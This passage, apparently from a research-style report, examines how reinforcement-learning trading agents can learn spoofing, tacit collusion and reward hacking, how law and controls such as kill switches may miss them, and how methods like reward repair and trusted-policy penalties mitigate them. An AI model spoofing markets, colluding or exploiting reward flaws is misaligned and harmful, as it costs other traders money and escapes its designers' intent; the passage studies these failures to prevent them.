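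A learned strategy could leave the same record of orders, but there might be no such testimony, because the designer asked only for profit. Examining the network might not help either, because, as Law360's *Artificial Intent* notes, even the designers of a neural network can't explain precisely how it produces an outcome.

Something like a purpose may still be measurable. Suppose an agent with shares to sell places a large buy order. The order has a 2 per cent chance of going through, which would cost the agent $50. Otherwise, other traders take it as a sign of demand, and the agent earns an extra $20 on its sales before cancelling. The order is worth

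$$0.98\times 20-0.02\times 50=\$18.60$$

on average. If nobody else could see it, it would be worth −$1. So the order pays only because it misleads others. An investigator with the agent and a realistic simulator could run this comparison, but the simulator would have to include traders who respond to orders. A court would also have to decide whether such a result counts as intent, and whose intent it is.

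Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021), in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, argue that AI trading could manipulate markets regardless of human intent and that existing law generally falls short. An intent test can even discourage owners from monitoring their agents, because an owner who recognises spoofing in an agent's orders and leaves it running gives prosecutors evidence of knowledge that they would otherwise lack. Other US rules reduce this problem. The CFTC's general ban on manipulation also covers reckless conduct, and firms registered with the CFTC must supervise their trading diligently, whatever their intent.

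The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, defines manipulation mostly by its effects. An order can be manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or if it holds the price at an artificial level. A trader can defend the order by showing a legitimate reason and an accepted market practice. The regulation explicitly covers orders from algorithms, and regulators can generally impose a fine without proving intent. A companion directive requires criminal penalties only for serious, intentional cases.

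The EU test applies equally to a spoofing agent's orders whether its owner wanted lawful profit or cared only about money. Under the US test, either kind of owner may lack the required intent, unless they learned what the agent was doing and let it continue.

Regulators still have to find the manipulation under an effects test. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* argues that this is hard because European markets are fragmented and cross borders, and that black-box systems make it harder to decide who is liable. If regulators can't make wrongdoers pay, other traders keep bearing the cost.

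It isn't clear that US or EU antitrust law would apply to trading agents that collude without any agreement, as those studied by Dou and colleagues did. US law prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and EU law prohibits agreements and concerted practices.

In the UK, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime also makes individuals in financial firms accountable for their conduct and competence. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall warned in 2024 that heads of trading would be held responsible if an AI strategy went wrong. This gives somebody a reason to understand the agent before it trades, but it doesn't by itself compensate the traders who lost money.

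### What order limits and kill switches catch

EU technical standards that have applied since 2018 require firms to test a trading algorithm before they deploy it and again before any substantial update. The tests must ensure, among other things, that the system does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. Once the algorithm is live, the firm must block orders that are too large or too far from the market price, limit the number of messages it sends and monitor its trading in real time. It must also have a *kill switch*, which cancels all its outstanding orders at once, and automated surveillance for possible manipulation.

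In the US, the SEC's 2010 market access rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to set credit limits in advance and block orders that look erroneous. Knight paid $12 million in 2013 to settle the first case under the rule. In 2020 the CFTC, which regulates futures, withdrew a detailed proposal on algorithmic trading and instead adopted broad principles that require exchanges to prevent and limit disruptions.

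The table compares these controls with the failures described so far. It also includes limits on total losses, which Hall recommended for learning agents, according to the law firm Ashurst.

| Failure | Control most likely to catch it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway orders, as at Knight | Message and size limits, kill switch | Losses before the limit takes effect |
| Dumping 10,000 shares in the first minute | Price and size limits | A hasty sale within the limits |
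| A rare loss missing from the training data | Loss limit | A price jump straight past the limit |
| An agent stuck on a poor strategy | None | The whole cost |
| Manipulation with small orders | Surveillance | Patterns the surveillance doesn't recognise |
| Collusion by trading less | None | The whole cost |
| Many agents selling at once | A trading halt by the exchange | Selling before and after the halt |

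Order limits catch trades that are too large, too fast or badly priced, but a misspecified reward can cause harm through trades that are none of these. The agent that Tsaknaki and colleagues trained, for example, appears to have bought only about 0.05 shares at a time before selling. An agent that holds back in order to collude places smaller orders than a competitive one, so it is even less likely to reach a limit.

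Testing could in principle catch more, because the EU standards cover any unintended behaviour. But the firm first has to say what it intends, and a designer who left something out of the reward may leave it out of the test too. Tests in a simulator that replays old orders would also miss spoofing, for the reason given in the previous section.

If an agent keeps learning after deployment, each update changes its policy slightly, and no single change may be large enough to count as substantial. After 10,000 updates, the firm could be running a policy that nobody has tested. The firm can avoid this by freezing the weights and testing each new version, but then the agent can't adapt to a changing market between versions.

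A kill switch works only if a person or program detects when it is needed. That is easy when a firm is losing $10 million a minute, but much harder when an agent is making steady profits by distorting prices. Switching off can also add to instability. If many market makers use similar loss limits, a sharp fall may make them all cancel their orders at once, when sellers most need buyers.

For this reason, some proposals apply to the whole market. The International Monetary Fund, in *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (2024), advised regulators to consider redesigning trading halts and margin requirements (the deposits that traders post against losses) for sudden crashes that AI might cause. It also wanted large investors outside the banking system to disclose information relevant to their use of AI. In her speech, Breeden suggested exploring market-wide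 kill switches and the inclusion of public policy aims in the agents' own objectives, but she did not propose either as a rule.

Recent international guidance is not binding either. In June 2026, the FSB opened a consultation on its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). According to Business Quarter, it contains 12 practices, in areas such as management oversight, testing and incident handling. The EU's AI Act is binding, but its 2024 list of high-risk uses did not include trading, though it did include credit scoring and some insurance pricing.

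Breeden acknowledges that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a person probably cannot approve every action an agent takes. The Financial Policy Committee wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. Until those safeguards develop, the strictest controls will mostly protect firms from agents that trade too much or too fast, while other traders depend on regulators to notice when an agent profits at those traders' expense.

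## What reduces these failures, and at what cost?

Order limits and kill switches act on an agent after training. A designer can also intervene during training, but the remedy has to match the fault. If the agent is stuck in a local optimum, better exploration or a better critic may be enough, without changing the reward. If the reward is wrong, the designer has to correct it, add limits to it or keep the agent from relying completely on it.

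### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers write a reward with certain situations in mind, and it may be right in those and meaningless in others. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. They assume that the designer picked a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. If *w* stands for the true weights on features such as grass or dirt, the probability that the designer writes the weights *w̃* is

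$$P(\tilde w\mid w)\propto \exp\big(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi\big)$$

where φ̃ counts what an agent with the written reward meets in training, such as steps on grass, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every possible true reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran their test on a grid called Lavaland, where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map had no lava, so the designer's reward didn't account for it. Any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour on that map, so the agent is uncertain about lava's value. Uncertainty alone doesn't make the agent avoid lava, because if lava is as likely to be good as bad, its average value is zero, and an agent that maximises the average will walk straight through. The researchers therefore had the agent sample several plausible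 rewards and choose the route that scores best when each step is scored by the least favourable of them.

On test maps with 5 per cent lava, this agent entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. It did so even without a lava detector, when it received only 50 raw measurements for each cell. Both agents did worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained on the three familiar terrains. The literal agent did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The careful agent had to infer the true reward from terrain the classifier had already labelled, which made it harder to tell what it should be uncertain about.

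However, the agent avoids anything new, including good things such as an unexpected pot of gold. The method also has to solve a planning problem repeatedly, which is slow in large environments. The 2017 version covers only rewards that are weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows the true reward to take other forms, as long as a program can approximate the probabilities.

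The method offers little protection against a loophole in the training environment itself. The lagoon in CoastRunners was part of the game on which the boat trained, so an agent that assumes the written reward works well there would infer that the designer wanted circling. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments, and infers one true reward from all of them. This relies less on any single reward, but it assumes that the designer's mistakes are independent, and a designer who forgets about lava in one environment will probably forget about it in the others.

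### Learning or repairing a reward from people's choices

A designer who can't write a good reward may still recognise good behaviour. Preference-based methods show people pairs of recorded episodes and usually assume that they choose the first with probability

$$P(\text{first})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(G_1-G_2)}}$$

where *G* is an episode's return under the reward being learned. With a return 2 points higher, people should prefer the first episode 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the reward until these probabilities fit the actual choices. This takes many comparisons, and an agent can exploit errors in a learned reward just as it can in a written one.

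*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a less demanding approach that keeps the written reward and learns only a correction to it. Each round trains an agent on the current reward and collects choices between its episodes and those of a reference policy, which can be mediocre. Training keeps the correction near zero where the written reward already ranks the episodes the same way as the choice. Otherwise, it favours lowering the reward of the rejected episode over raising that of the chosen one. For the boat, this would mean reducing the reward for circling in the lagoon and leaving the rest of the game's score mostly alone.

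On the flawed rewards that Pan and colleagues wrote, the method matched or beat the alternatives, and it needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But a program made the comparisons by applying the formula above to the true reward. People are less consistent and can only reject behaviour they notice. A person who compares two trading episodes by their profits will prefer the more profitable one even if the agent was spoofing. Catching the spoofing would require examining the orders, which takes time and expertise. The designer also has to train a new agent in every round.

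### Limits instead of weights

A penalty requires the designer to say how much profit one unit of harm is worth, as with the inventory penalty ρ for market makers. A *constrained objective* requires only a limit:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d$$

Here *c* is the harm at each step, such as the size of the inventory, and *d* is the most that the designer will accept. A common way to train on this is to maximise

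$$J(\pi)-\kappa\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big]-d\Big)$$

and to raise κ while the agent exceeds the limit and lower it, though never below zero, while the agent is within it. The algorithm therefore finds the penalty weight itself. At the best policy, κ is also roughly the return that one more unit of allowance would bring, so the designer can see what the limit costs.

A limit on an average can still allow extremes. A market maker that holds 100,000 shares in one episode out of a hundred and none in the others holds 1,000 on average. To keep every episode within the limit, the designer has to block the orders that would breach it. The agent can also still do harm that *c* doesn't measure. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that constraints only move the difficulty from writing a reward to choosing constraints and their weights. This seems slightly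 too harsh, because "hold no more than 1,000 shares" is easier to choose and check than a value for ρ, although the designer still has to think of a harm before they can limit it.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer can penalise unfamiliar behaviour in general instead of naming each harm. Laidlaw and colleagues start from a trusted policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. They call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward across the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the trusted one.

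Average speed fits this definition. In ordinary driving, faster traffic correlates with shorter commutes. Cars that wait forever on a slip road are extremely rare, so they hardly affect the correlation, but training an agent to maximise average speed makes them common. The correlation breaks down because optimisation takes the agent to states where nobody had reason to expect it to hold.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true result. Let *g* be the agent's gain in proxy return over the trusted policy, in standard deviations of the proxy reward under that policy. The gain in true return, in the corresponding units, is at least

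$$\frac{g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\;D}{r},\qquad D^2=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)}-1\right]$$

where μ gives the share of time that the new policy (π) or the trusted one (0) spends in each state and action, with later steps discounted. *D*² is called the χ² divergence. With *r* = 0.8, *D* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.4, the true gain is at least 0.125. The guarantee doesn't cover a policy that does anything the trusted one never does. This suggests training on the proxy return minus a penalty proportional to *D*, which is smaller when the correlation is higher.

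Developers of language models already use a similar penalty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes how they subtract from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence between the new model's answers and a reference model's. Comparing actions is enough when an answer is a single action, but not over many steps, because small differences in actions can add up to very different states. Suppose a trusted market maker buys or sells one share at each step with equal chances, and a new one buys 55 per cent of the time. The KL divergence between their actions is only 0.005 per step, but after 1,000 steps the new agent holds 100 shares on average, more than three standard deviations from the trusted agent's average inventory. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same effect in the insulin task, where giving slightly less insulin each time led to dangerous glucose levels.

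The χ² divergence is also more sensitive than KL to states that the trusted policy rarely visits. If an agent spends half its time in a state that the trusted policy visits 1 per cent of the time, *D* is 4.9 and the KL divergence is 1.6. If the trusted policy visits it only 0.1 per cent of the time, *D* rises to 15.8 and the KL divergence to 2.8.

Measuring *D* exactly is impractical in a large task, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish one policy's states and actions from the other's, and used its output to estimate the penalty. They tested this on three of the tasks from Pan and colleagues, although in the insulin task they used health as the true reward and cost as the proxy. The table gives the median true return of five runs, with the χ² divergence used for both kinds of penalty.

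| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| With a penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| With a penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the traffic and insulin tasks, the penalty on states and actions achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement gained by training on the true reward. In the epidemic task it achieved 11 per cent, and even the best variant, which used KL on states alone, reached only −10.24, or 21 per cent. Staying close to the trusted policy gave up most of the improvement there because that policy was far from good. The results also somewhat overstate what a designer could expect in practice, because they use the penalty strength that gave the best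 true return, and a designer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength that way.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the guarantee weak and calculate the exact worst case over all true rewards with correlation *r*:

$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{D^2-g^2}$$

In the example above, this gives 0.14 instead of 0.125. At the highest possible proxy gain for that *D*, 0.5, it gives 0.40 instead of 0.25. Both formulas cross zero at the same *g*, so for a known *r* the same policies count as safe under both, and the formulas differ only in which of those policies training favours. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than the earlier method in five environments, which is encouraging, although their method directly maximises worst-case return.

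### Discounting rewards by uncertainty

A designer without a trusted policy can try to detect unreliable rewards from disagreement. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trained several reward models and used either the lowest of their scores or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, extends this idea by scoring each action as

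$$\frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)}$$

where μ is the average of five estimates of the action's value, σ_m is the spread of those estimates and σ_h is the spread of three annotators' ratings. With the published settings, the denominator is 1 + σ_m + σ_h.

In a six-by-six grid, the agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and 4 for each visit to a trap, which the designer wanted it to avoid. An ordinary Q-learning agent visited the trap 16.2 times per episode, and Singha's agent almost never did. On a larger grid, Singha's method reduced trap visits by 93.6 per cent compared with a deep Q-network. A constrained algorithm made almost no difference there, with 4,301 visits against 4,290, though the paper doesn't specify which harm it limited.

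These results are weak evidence. The annotators were simulated, and Singha gave one of them much noisier ratings in the traps (a standard deviation of 1.0) than elsewhere (0.2), so the test built in the signal that the method uses to detect flawed states. The agent may also have avoided the traps without reaching the goal. Its reported true return of −4.0 matches wandering for all 40 steps at −0.1 each, but its observed return of 9.1 matches reaching the goal on the tenth step. The paper reports a gap of 3.2 between the two returns, but by its own definition the gap is 13.1.

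The discount also seems too weak to explain the result. Singha reports annotator uncertainty of about 1.25 in the trap, which would reduce a reward of 4 to about 1.8. An agent that repeatedly stepped in and out of the trap would still collect a discounted return of about 17, more than it would get from reaching the goal. This calculation discounts only the reward, as in the paper's convergence proof, whereas the scoring formula discounts the whole estimated value.

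No independent test of Singha's method seems to have appeared, but similar methods have a more basic limit, which is that language models can exploit a group of reward models when every member makes the same mistake. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found five ways in which this happened, including one where answers doubled in length.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that disagreement can't reveal such an error. If every judge overrates an answer by 3 points, their scores are identical to those of accurate judges rating an answer that really is 3 points better. Only outside evidence can distinguish the two cases. Adding judges doesn't help much either. If *J* judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

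$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7 and a hundred are worth just under 2.

### When one remedy undoes another

Exploration helps a stuck agent by taking it to states it seldom visits, but those are also the states where a designer is most likely to have overlooked a flaw in the reward. In Singha's simulations, an exploration bonus for disagreement between value estimates drew one agent towards the states with distorted rewards. Staying near a trusted policy keeps an agent away from seldom-visited states, but may also keep it at a poor optimum.

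The ten-step task from earlier shows how hard it can be to get both right. Stopping at once earns a reward of 1, finishing earns 10, and giving up partway earns nothing. Suppose the trusted policy continues with probability 0.5 at each step, and treat each episode as a single choice. The penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend depends on the correlation *r* that the designer assumes. For two values of *r*, the table shows the best policy under the penalised reward and its true return, both if the reward of 10 is intended and if it is a bug and only stopping at once has any value.

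| Policy | Episodes finished | True return if 10 is intended | True return if 10 is a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | 0.1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Penalty for *r* = 0.84 | 6% | 1.6 | 0.94 |
| Penalty for *r* = 0.90 | 100% | 10 | 0 |

If the payment is a bug, the actual correlation is 0.84. A designer who uses that value is safe, while one who assumes 0.90 gets an agent that exploits the bug in every episode. If the payment is intended, the designer who uses 0.84 gives up 84 per cent of the available return. The agent trains on the same rewards in both cases, so its data can't show which designer is right. Someone has to look at what finishing involves and decide whether it is wanted.

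A sensible order is therefore to explore aggressively in a simulator, treat any surprisingly high score as a possible loophole, and repair the reward before the agent trades. The reward-repair method already works roughly this way, since it trains an agent on the current reward and then collects judgements of what the agent found. This approach requires more training and more human attention, and it cannot reveal a loophole that exists only in the real market.

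### Two constraints on a market maker

Suppose we train a market-making agent on profit. At first it stays idle because trading costs exceed what it has learned to earn. With more exploration it starts trading, but it also discovers the decoy order from the previous section, which is worth $18.60 on average and which it cancels 98 per cent of the time. It now places 20 decoys an hour. It also cancels 400 genuine orders an hour to keep its prices up to date, and each of these cancellations is worth $1.

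A limit of 300 cancellations an hour would not stop any decoys, because the agent would give up its least valuable cancellations first. It would drop about 120 honest ones, lose $120 an hour and leave more outdated prices in the market. The limit would reduce decoys only if it were set below about 20 cancellations an hour, and by then the agent would have lost nearly all of the $400 it earned from honest cancellations.

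A better constraint would require each order to have a positive expected profit even if no other trader reacted to it. This would rule out the decoy and allow most legitimate orders, though it could also block a useful hedge. An agent could still find orders that each meet the constraint but together mislead other traders.

A designer can limit how far the agent's own trades may move the price from the day's opening level. In the earlier example with square-root impact, a trader bought four shares one at a time, raised the price from $100 to $104, sold them together and made $4. With a limit of $2, the trader can buy only two shares, which cost $202 and sell for $202.59, a profit of 59 cents. The limit cuts the profit from this manipulation by 85 per cent but doesn't end it, because the agent can try again the next day.

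The same limit can be costly when the agent needs to sell quickly. Suppose it holds nine shares at $100 and learns that the price is about to fall to $90. Selling all nine would move the price by $3, so the limit allows it to sell only four. It ends up about $40 worse off than if it had sold everything. A looser limit would avoid this loss but leave more room for manipulation.

Enforcing the limit also requires an estimate of how far the price would have moved without the agent. In simulations by Tsaknaki and colleagues, random price movements made estimates of price impact badly wrong. An estimate that counts only completed trades also misses decoys, which move the price without trading.

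Neither constraint would prevent collusion through cautious trading, which needs fewer cancellations and moves the price less. Staying close to a trusted policy would help only if that policy competed properly. If the firm's existing market maker already quotes wide spreads, the penalty for departing from its policy would discourage the new agent from narrowing them.
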